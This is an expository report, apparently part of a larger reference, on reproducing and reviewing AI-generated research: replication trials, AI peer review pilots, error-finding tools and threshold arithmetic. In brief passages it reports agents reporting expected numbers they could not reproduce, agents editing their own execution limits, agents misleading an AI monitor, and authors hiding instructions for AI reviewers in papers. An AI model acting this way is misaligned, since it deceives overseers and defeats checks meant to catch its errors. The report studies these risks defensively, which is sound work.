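Some journals now require authors to submit a replication package containing their data and code, but many papers still aren't fully reproducible. The Social Science Reproduction Platform grades papers from 1 (no data or code) to 10 (fully reproducible), and *REPRO-Bench* (2025) reports that fewer than 40% of them had reached the top level by June 2024. It also cites a large reproduction of economics and political science papers that found coding errors in 25% of them, not counting minor faults such as wrong file paths.

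*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that builders release code for 83% of systems, but random seeds and execution traces (step-by-step records of what the agent did) for only 38%. Without the seeds and traces, outsiders can't repeat exactly what the agent did.

Logs and code also help reviewers find errors. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an automated auditor looked for four kinds of fault in AI-written research. It did little better than chance when given only the paper, but much better when given the logs and code, partly because the logs listed all the results from which the research agent had picked the best. The study recommends that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript.

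### The trial with 103 teams

In 2024, ordinary chatbots could not reliably rerun research by themselves. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. The trial ran at seven events between February and November 2024 and used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, and the organisers trusted them not to read the paper, data or code themselves.

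Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code. It had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a conclusion holds up. The organisers had already found coding errors in the papers but had not made them public.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
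|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as AI-assisted teams, although the two groups were about equally good at reproducing results. The differences in how many minor errors they found could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some people may have tried less hard because they left part of the responsibility to the AI.

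The trial also shows that a successful rerun is weak evidence that a paper's code is correct. Nearly every human-only team reproduced the published numbers from a paper with known coding errors. On average, teams across the three groups missed about 85% of the known errors. However, the organisers had chosen results they could already reproduce, so the trial does not measure how many errors reruns would expose in unscreened papers.

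There are other reasons for caution. The trial used only 12 papers, all from social science. Participants received co-authorship however well they did, so some may not have tried very hard. Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led result as a lower bound on what AI could do.

### Stronger agents

Later agents have done far better at rerunning code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 221 tasks from 54 papers, with no human help. Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 62.1% and 35.8% on the same measures. It often failed to get the code running, for example because a file path worked only on the original author's computer.

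These results are not directly comparable with the 37% from the 2024 trial. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that had been identical in three manual runs. That made it a fair test of the agents, but real submissions will be messier. They also did not test whether the agents could find coding errors, which was the harder part of the 2024 trial.

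The ten impossible tasks lacked the necessary data or code, and both agents recognised that all ten were impossible. When the agents also received the published paper, Claude recognised only 63% and Codex 90%. Alizadeh and colleagues explain that agents that could see the expected number tended to report it instead of saying that they could not reproduce it. A developer should therefore hide the reported results from the agent doing the rerun and compare the two afterwards.

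Reimplementing a method from its description is harder than running existing code. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that on PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% and human experts 41%. They add that no agent tested on a 2026 benchmark reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. Such scores can become outdated quickly. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests agents on rerunning existing code, the top score was 21% in 2024, but a late-2025 model reached 78%.

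### What an AI author can record

Making work reproducible is a chore for human researchers, who have to tidy up months of scripts, remember why they excluded certain data, and answer emails years later. An AI agent works entirely on a computer, so its developer can automatically save every command, software version, random seed and failed run. Frozen mini-papers like those in Anthropic's August study add a description of the method to compare with the code.

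The recording system should be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can edit its log can delete failed runs. Readers need those runs to judge whether a success was due to luck. This worry is realistic. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention that agents in an earlier system, the AI Scientist, edited their own execution limits.

Their own project shows the value of good records. Their agents built a program that produced bounds for optimisation problems, together with certificates that a separate checker could verify. At first the agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 problems. An agent's later audit found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. Rerunning the original program with the original checker would have given 269 again. But because the agents had kept every record, they could repair the checker and test all the old certificates, of which only 188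 passed. A new run with the repaired system certified 203, and none of the earlier bounds turned out to be false.

The computing is cheap when the models are small. Retraining all 1,601 methods from the August study, at half an hour each on one processor, would take about 800 processor-hours and cost about $2,400 at an assumed $3 an hour. Training every method with five new seeds would cost about $12,000, which would pay for only 80 hours of expert reading at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

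Experiments on frontier models are harder to reproduce. One training run may need many processors for days, and the developer could use those processors for something else. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the experiment because the developer does not release the model. Even the developer may be unable to repeat it if the work relied on another company's model that is no longer available. The developer could give outside reviewers supervised access to its systems, or run the method many times on a small open model and only once or twice on the large one, though good results on the small model may not carry over.

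### How much rerunning could lower the threshold

Suppose half of all wrong results show up on rerunning, and the developer catches 90% of those before a person reads the paper. Both shares are assumptions. Rerunning then removes 45% of the wrong results. If the human reviewer catches the baseline 30% of the rest, the combined detection rate is

s = 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.615

and the usefulness threshold becomes

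p* = (0.385 × 10 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.385 × 10) ≈ 0.83

which is down from 0.90. The table varies the assumptions. None of its values comes from measurements of AI alignment research.

| Check | s | r | c | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review only (baseline) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Half of errors show up on rerunning | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Only a quarter show up | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
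| Half show up, and human reviewers find only errors of that kind | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Half show up, but one correct result in ten fails the rerun | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Half show up, and each rerun costs 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Replicating on new data exposes another quarter | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The 90% looks plausible for outright failures. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which automated verifiers with access to logs caught nearly all the execution failures researchers had planted, but fewer mismatches between paper and code. The assumption that half of all errors show up on rerunning has much weaker support. Some of the shortcuts in Anthropic's April study would have passed a rerun, and many papers with coding errors in Brodeur's trial did pass one. As agents get better at producing code that works and numbers that match, the remaining errors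 will probably be ones that rerunning cannot expose.

Even if the developer caught every error that shows up on rerunning, the threshold would fall only to 0.82, because catching the other half of the errors would still depend on human review. Replicating on new data, shown in the last row, could therefore be worth much more, although that row doesn't include its extra cost.

Under the half and 90% assumptions, a rerun improves on the baseline only if it costs less than about 0.32 of what a correct result is worth. For a result worth $10,000, the limit is about $3,200, and rerunning a small model costs far less. If one run on a frontier model cost $50,000, the result would have to be worth almost $160,000 to justify it, so the developer should save such reruns for results that a lot depends on.

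### Keeping track of what nobody has checked

To choose those results, the developer has to know which claims nobody has checked and what relies on them. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose a way to track both. Verification debt is the checking still needed before others can rely on a claim, method or result. A claim with verification debt may still be true.

Someone takes on verification debt when they use an unchecked idea to support another claim or decision, but not while they treat it as a guess. By this definition, Dongryul Kim took on verification debt when he used OpenAI's unchecked proof to simplify his own research.

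In alignment research, an agent might report that a probe detects hidden goals in a small model. Another agent might then use the probe to choose a training method, which the developer cites in its safety assessment. If the probe's good score came from a mislabelled run, the choice of training method and the safety assessment both depend on a faulty result, but the people writing the assessment may never have looked at the probe.

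Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest keeping a shared map of the research. It would link questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, and record whether each came from a person or an AI, who checked it and when. If a test failed, everyone could see which later claims need to be rechecked.

The map also has decision gates. Before the research passes a gate, someone must check the claims the next stage depends on, or an accountable person must explicitly accept the remaining debt. For an AI developer, releasing a new model would be an obvious gate.

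Debt grows quickly when one claim rests on several others. Suppose a safety argument needs five results, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. If nobody checks them, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. That rises to 66% if all five pass the baseline human review, and to 79% if they also pass the reruns assumed above, which still leaves about a one in five chance that at least one is wrong.

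The developer could measure its debt by the number of unchecked claims, their age, how much harm an error would do, and how many later claims depend on them. The last two measures are also a good guide to which claims justify an expensive rerun. AI agents could draw and update most of the map, but Celik and Al-Hashimi want people to decide which claims count as checked. They point out that agreement among several agents is not independent evidence if the agents relied on the same sources or on each other's work.

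Nobody has yet shown that the map improves research. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose comparing projects that use it with projects that do not, and counting the time spent maintaining it. They also warn that a neat diagram can make a weak argument look strong, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. A manager facing a release date could accept the debt at every gate without reading much of it, so each entry should at least list what the reviewer reran and include the output.

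## AI-written reviews beside human ones

Rerunning a paper's code misses many errors that reviewers can find only by reading the paper carefully. Human reviewers are scarce, so journals and conferences have begun to try AI reviewers too. Nobody appears to have tested AI reviewers on alignment research in particular, so the evidence comes from other fields, though the largest trial took place at an AI conference.

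### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26, a major AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions in 2025, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to judge them. The organisers also gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

Each AI review was clearly labeled and contained no score or recommendation. It did not replace a human reviewer, so every paper still had at least two human reviews at that stage. Senior committee members could read all the reviews when they decided which papers to keep. If a paper was kept, its authors could reply to the AI review as they could to the human ones.

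OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five passes:

- the story, meaning the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim
- the presentation
- the evaluations, including baselines, data and statistics
- the correctness of equations, proofs and algorithms
- the significance of the work compared with earlier publications

The model could run code during the evaluation and correctness passes and search the web during the significance pass. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. All the reviews were ready in less than a day. They cost under $1 per paper, or less than $23,000 altogether, and OpenAI donated the credits.

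The organisers inspected the output for the first 30% of papers by hand before continuing. A second model, o4-mini, then checked the finished reviews for any that revealed an author's identity, contained offensive or biased language, or lacked a required part, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The team also checked 1,356 citations from 100 reviews and found only one real mistake, a paper credited to the wrong venue.

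Most of this checking could not establish whether the criticisms were right. The second model never saw the papers. Apart from the early inspection by hand, only GPT-5 compared each review with its paper, when it reread its own draft.

### What authors and reviewers thought

Authors and committee members could rate the AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, and the table gives the reported differences in average rating.

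| What respondents rated | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
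| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

The ratings are opinions from people who knew which reviews came from AI. Only 2,009 responses were about AI reviews, so they cover at most 9% of the papers. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Comparing the averages for human and AI reviews therefore partly means comparing authors with committee members, who were less enthusiastic about the AI reviews.

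Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Others complained about long reviews full of minor points, a problem Kirgis and colleagues had also seen in AI feedback.

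Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. In some of the other cases, they had probably already found the same faults. But if an AI reviewer spots a fatal error and nobody acts on it, the detection rate does not rise.

### Judging one criticism at a time

An overall opinion of a review may not show that it mixes good and bad criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge each criticism separately. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*.

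The journals had already published the human reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the paper as it stood before peer review. They could open its supplementary files and code, and each could raise up to five points.

For each point, a scientist first decided whether it was correct, meaning that the fault existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientist then rated correct points as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If a point was at least marginally significant, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A point passed in full only if it was correct, significant and well supported.

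| Reviewer | Correct points | Points that passed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but more of their correct points mattered. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column was statistically significant. Two scientists who independently scored 27 of the papers agreed on whether a point was correct 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time, so the AI reviewers' advantage depends on judgments of significance, the least reliable part of the scoring.

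GPT-5.2 had a higher share of good points, but the best human reviewers made about twice as many points that passed in full, partly because GPT-5.2 was limited to five. Kim and colleagues later let a newer model, GPT-5.4, make up to 15. By an AI judge's count, the share of good human points that the AI reviewer also raised rose from 27% to 42%.

The scientists' most common complaint was that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to repeat the analysis, although researchers at CERN usually keep that material internal. Alignment is a young field and some of its habits may be bad, so such objections could occasionally be useful there.

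Other mistakes were misreadings. Claude complained that an air-quality paper had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the authors had described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Someone has to check each such objection against the paper before rejecting it.

The scientists also praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading code. One admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long. Having AI reviewers read code could be especially valuable for alignment research, where it might expose shortcuts like those in Anthropic's April study.

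### Why three AI reviewers add less than three people

An extra reviewer is most useful for noticing what the others missed. Kim and colleagues counted two points as the same if they criticised the same part of a paper for the same reason. A single AI reviewer overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as a second human did, raising 27.1% of the first human's points compared with 25.8%. About a quarter of the AI points matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct.

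AI reviewers overlap with each other much more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired every point from one reviewer with every point from another. When both reviewers were AI, 21.0% of the pairs matched, compared with 3.1% when both were human (elsewhere the paper gives 20.9% and 3.4%). GPT-5.4 did the matching, and it agreed with people on 92.7% of 164 test pairs.

These percentages are lower than the 25.8% because they count pairs. Two people who make nine points each have 81 possible pairs, so sharing two or three points gives a match rate of about 3%. Shorter lists raise the rate because there are fewer pairs. Two AI reviewers with four points each have only 16, so one shared point would give 6%. But to reach 21%, they would have to share roughly three of their four points.

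The second and third AI reviewers mostly repeat the first. If one finds 27% of a human reviewer's points, three whose misses were independent would together find 61%. The three in the study found only 46%, about what two independent reviewers would find. Some of the shortfall may come from unusual points that hardly any other reviewer would raise.

The three models came from three different companies, so using models from several companies does not guarantee independent opinions. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI agent that wrote the paper. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement people, not replace them.

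### AI reviews against well-paid experts

King and Worthington (2026) reach a bolder conclusion in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics well to comment on drafts before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

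Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, first with only the paper and the instructions rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, then with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which, and three former journal editors ranked ten randomly chosen pairs.

GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair, and the editors preferred it 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. AI reviews were rated higher on average in all seven areas: sources, weaknesses, methods, theory, framing, communication, and figures and tables. King and Worthington add that the AI invented no sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

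An AI judge may prefer AI prose. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company and tested for this bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Their paper describes the test, although Musgrave claims in *The Machine Starts* that they ran none. Musgrave's stronger objection is that the judges did not have the papers. This is true of the overall ranking, which relied on the reviews alone, and a judge who has not read the paper cannot tell whether a confident criticism is right. King and Worthington partly address this by separately checking the reviews' claims against the manuscripts.

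The purpose of the reviews also limits what the comparison shows, because rapidPeer asks for comprehensive, constructive comments that help authors improve a draft. For this reason, Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the study a limited demonstration and thinks publication decisions still need an accountable editor. A review could do best on every measure in the study by making many sensible suggestions and still miss the one bug that invalidates the result, so the comparison doesn't measure how often reviews catch such bugs.

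King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers or what would happen if all of science switched to AI reviewers. They worry that AI favours conventional ideas and could make research more uniform. King also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what good science is. That question would be even more awkward if an AI company used its own model to review research on that model's safety.

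Even so, King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews, which goes well beyond what Kim and colleagues recommend. The two sets of results are partly compatible, because King and Worthington compared single reviews. The AI review could be better in each comparison even if a panel of AI reviewers all missed the same errors.

The studies conflict on accuracy. In the Nature-family study, AI reviewers made incorrect points about twice as often as the best humans, while King and Worthington found the reverse. This may be because they used a newer model or checked claims differently. Two other recent comparisons they cite also conflict. Human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Until someone resolves the conflict,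 using AI reviewers alongside human ones is safer than replacing the humans.

### Authors who mislead the AI

Authors control most of what an AI reviewer reads. They can hide an instruction to the model in the file, or learn what kind of writing it scores highly and produce more of it. Biswas and colleagues kept their exact prompts secret to make such tricks harder.

Under King and Worthington's proposed policy, authors would run the journal's official prompt themselves and send the editor the paper, the AI review and their response. Authors could use the review to fix mistakes before submitting, but a dishonest author could also keep rewriting the paper until the review became favourable. The editor could guard against this by running a second AI review with a private prompt, as King and Worthington also suggest.

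An AI agent can rewrite a paper in minutes. Suppose a review catches a wrong result 30% of the time. If the agent can reword the paper and try again, and the two reviews are independent, both will catch the error only 9% of the time. A developer should therefore keep every version of a paper and limit how often agents can request a review. Some agents in Anthropic's August study tried to mislead the AI monitor that approved their proposals.

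Honest authors also adapt to AI review. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that automated checks encourage more work of the kind that passes them, even if the checks are meant only to inform human reviewers. Authors may put less effort into theory or exploratory work that the checks do not reward. In alignment research, this could mean less work on threat models.

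### Reviewers who defer to the AI

Human reviewers may trust an AI review too much. The 13.8% figure from AAAI-26 suggests that most committee members kept their own opinions, but people do not always notice what has influenced them. Too much trust may also help explain why teams with ChatGPT found fewer major coding errors in the trial by Brodeur and colleagues.

Many reviewers already let AI write their reviews. At ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, a detector classified about 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* describes two Italian researchers who received two identical reviews of one paper, apparently because both reviewers had used the same AI. The editor agreed to disregard both and look for new reviewers. A developer who did not notice the duplication would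 mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* argues that once a reviewer submits an AI draft with few changes, nobody can easily tell where human responsibility ends. Before a developer relies on a safety result, a named person should have to explain why they accepted it.

Conferences have different rules on AI in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) lists AAAI as using AI reviews, while CVPR, a computer vision conference, prohibits reviewers from using AI and ACL, a language-processing conference, lets them use it to polish their writing. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends that journals use AI openly and only for tasks where they can validate its work. Authors should be able to respond, human reviewers should remain responsible for the final judgement, and journals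 should run pilots that measure whether decisions become more accurate.

A developer could also ask human reviewers to record a verdict before they see the AI review. Comparing that verdict with their final one would show how often the AI review changed their minds, and whether it did so for good reasons.

### What one more reader does to the threshold

Suppose an AI review works like one more independent reader who catches 30% of wrong results. Together with the human reviewer, the detection rate is then

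s = 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

At about a dollar per paper, the review adds almost nothing to the cost c. The usefulness threshold becomes

p* = (0.49 × 10 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.49 × 10) ≈ 0.86

compared with 0.90 for human review alone. The overlap figures from the Nature-family study give some support for treating one AI reviewer as an extra reader, but the 0.3 is an assumption, like every other input in the table.

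| Reviewers | s | r | c | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human (baseline) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| One human and one AI | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| The same, but checking the AI's objections takes as long as a human review | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| The same, but either reviewer can reject a result alone | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| The same, but the human just copies the AI's verdict half the time | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
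| One human and three AIs that are worth two | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| One human and three fully independent AIs | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| One human and one AI that catches 60% of errors | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.78 |

Several ordinary problems would each remove about half of the gain from the AI review. One likely problem is false objections. If 14% of an AI reviewer's points are wrong, as with GPT-5.2, a review with four independent points has a 45% chance of including at least one wrong point. A developer that rejected results based only on the AI's objections would lose good work, so a person has to check them, and that person's time costs far more than the dollar spent on the review.

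The 0.3 catch rate may be too low for newer models. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the best model in a medical test found 96% of the planted errors. An AI that caught even 60% of the fatal errors in alignment papers would lower the threshold to 0.78, a larger drop than from adding two more AI reviewers that mostly repeat the first.

Replacing the human reviewer would gain much less. If the AI worked alone at s = 0.3 and cost nothing, the threshold would still be 0.89.

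## Tools that find errors and save reviewers' time

Some tools list suspected errors in a paper, each with the passage it concerns, and leave a person to judge them. This gives the reviewer less to read than a full AI review, which is another long document. Suppose a tool reports that the main result on page 4 doesn't match the table on page 9. A reviewer can confirm or dismiss that in a minute or two, but might have needed hours of careful reading to notice it.

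Error-finding tools help reviewers only if they find the faults that matter without raising too many false alarms. Researchers have much better measurements of how many faults these tools find than of how many false alarms they raise.

### One hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. His first errors were simple enough that AI models easily caught them, so he made them subtler, often by deleting text. From one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated.

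Between March and June 2026, he ran the papers through general AI models from three companies and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments per paper | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 51 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 36 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 31 | about $50 |
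| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 20 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 13 | (subscription) |

Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling the results of eleven different systems did, catching 93 in total. If the systems had missed errors independently, eleven with these scores would have caught nearly every error, so they clearly miss some of the same ones.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a careful reader would wonder whether they had tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

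Omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to know what a paper of that kind should contain and look for each item, whereas a false statement often conflicts with a table, an equation or another sentence. Litvak mentions AbsenceBench, a test that gives AI models a document and a copy with parts removed. Models are bad at identifying the missing parts even with both versions, and the systems in his study saw only the shortened one.

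An AI agent's alignment paper can easily mislead by leaving things out, such as failed runs. A developer could give the review tool the agent's logs to compare with the paper, and a checklist of what every paper must report, like the one that helped junior reviewers of medical papers.

### The cost of false alarms

Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, which leaves roughly 440 other comments. Some may describe real faults in the original papers, and others may be wrong. If a reviewer needed five minutes to check each comment, checking all the comments on one paper would take more than four hours, as long as the complete expert review assumed earlier for Anthropic's August study.

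The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, so a high score may partly reflect indiscriminate commenting. Full AI reviews involve a similar trade-off. In an automated test by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Pro raised 38% of the human reviewers' good points, more than GPT-5.4 did. But only 53% of Gemini's own points were good, compared with 94% of GPT-5.4's.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including machine learning and genomics. Their best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and pooling six models raised this to 83.3%. The best system caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to equations, which would suit alignment research, where experiments matter more than algebra. However, AI models wrote and filtered the planted errors, which may have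 made them easier for other AI models to spot.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms in this test either, but they collected votes from users of a public version of the tool. Users voted down 283 comments, of which an AI judge classified 38.5% as false alarms and another 17.3% as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures cannot provide an overall false alarm rate.

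Running a tool repeatedly can make the problem worse. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. After ten runs, a person would have to sort through about 100 issues to find one critical error.

### Proposing errors, then testing each one

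*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a system from Stanford University that checks the possible errors it finds before passing anything to a person. It is designed for mathematical problems where AI produces many solutions but few are right, so rejecting a correct one could mean losing a discovery. The researchers therefore limit the share of correct solutions that the system may reject, for example to 5%, and within that limit try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. In this reference's terms, they cap the false rejection rate r and maximise the detection rate s.

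The system works as follows:

1. An AI model divides the solution into two parts and then divides each part again, unless a part is already too simple to split.
2. The model searches the whole solution and every part for errors, always with the full text available. At this stage it tries to miss nothing, even if many suspicions turn out to be wrong.
3. A validator, which can be the same model with different instructions, examines one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this judgement 16 times.
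4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one proposed error received.
5. If the score reaches a cutoff, the system rejects the solution. Otherwise, the solution goes to a human expert.

Suppose the model proposes three errors in a proof, and the validator judges each one 16 times, calling them serious 2, 5 and 15 times respectively. The proof's score is 15/16, or 0.94, so a cutoff of 0.9 would reject it. Without the third error, the score would be 0.31, and the proof would go to an expert.

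The design assumes that checking one specific error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues compared it with voting, in which a model judges the entire solution many times and each judgement counts as a vote. On one test, going from 16 votes to 64 brought no improvement. More votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model would reject a solution, but they don't improve its judgement.

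The comparison used three sets of mathematical solutions. Nie and colleagues chose fairly weak models to imitate cases where problems are too hard for the AI to solve reliably. The table gives the results for one of these models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with false rejections limited to 5%.

| Test | Wrong and correct solutions | Wrong ones rejected by voting | Wrong ones rejected by OSVerify | Reduction in wrong solutions left for people |
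|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 52% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 50% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 34% |

The average reduction is about 46%. Giving the validator extra training raised it to 57%.

These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Nie and colleagues chose each cutoff using the same solutions on which they measured it. In a fairer test, they set the cutoff using 100 correct solutions to other Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 correct ones. This is a good result, but with only 50 correct solutions, the true rate at which OSVerify rejects correct solutions could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To choose a cutoff, an alignment developer would also need a set of results known to be correct,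 which would be hard to assemble for fuzzy tasks.

The 46% is a reduction in wrong solutions that people have to read, which is not the same as a reduction in all their reading. For every correct solution that gets through, the number of solutions an expert reads is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / [p(1 − r)]

If only one solution in ten is correct, raising s, the share of incorrect solutions the filter rejects, from 0.384 to 0.704, as on Putnam100, reduces the number of solutions reviewers must read per correct one from 6.8 to 3.8. If eight in ten are correct, that number falls only from 1.16 to 1.08. An AI good enough to approach the usefulness threshold would mostly produce correct results, so the filter would save reviewers little time and would mainly reduce the number of errors that reach them.

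A developer concerned with safety might also tolerate more false rejections, since one accepted error can undo many good results. This would have helped little on the research-level problems, where raising the limit on false rejections from 5% to 10% increased the share of wrong solutions rejected only from 58.0% to 60.8%.

Nie and colleagues also tried OSVerify on real papers, using stronger models. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they checked, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after corrections, so a developer who had rejected the papers outright would have lost valid conclusions. A flagged paper should usually be repaired, if possible, before anyone considers rejecting it.

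The system also found mistakes in papers that mathematics journals had published or were considering. Nie and colleagues report that the original authors confirmed errors in published papers. In a paper on a 50-year-old problem in number theory, OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. This example is impressive, but Nie and colleagues don't report the number of papers checked, errors confirmed or false alarms, so we can't tell how often the tool works.

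### Mistakes in published AI papers

Machine-learning papers are closer to alignment research. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker with OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, ICLR or the journal TMLR. One model looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number that contradicts a table, and a second tried to remove false alarms. Checking each paper cost less than $0.50.

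The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Overall, 99% of the papers had at least one flag, so rejecting every flagged paper would have left almost none.

Bianchi and colleagues then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed that 263 (83.2%) were real mistakes. That leaves about one false alarm per paper, which a reviewer could easily tolerate. Some false alarms were trivial to dismiss. In one, the checker flagged a formula because the software that converted the paper to text had dropped a square root. But Bianchi and colleagues had built the checker themselves, and they sampled only papers in which it had flagged a potentially serious mistake, so it may be less accurate on other papers.

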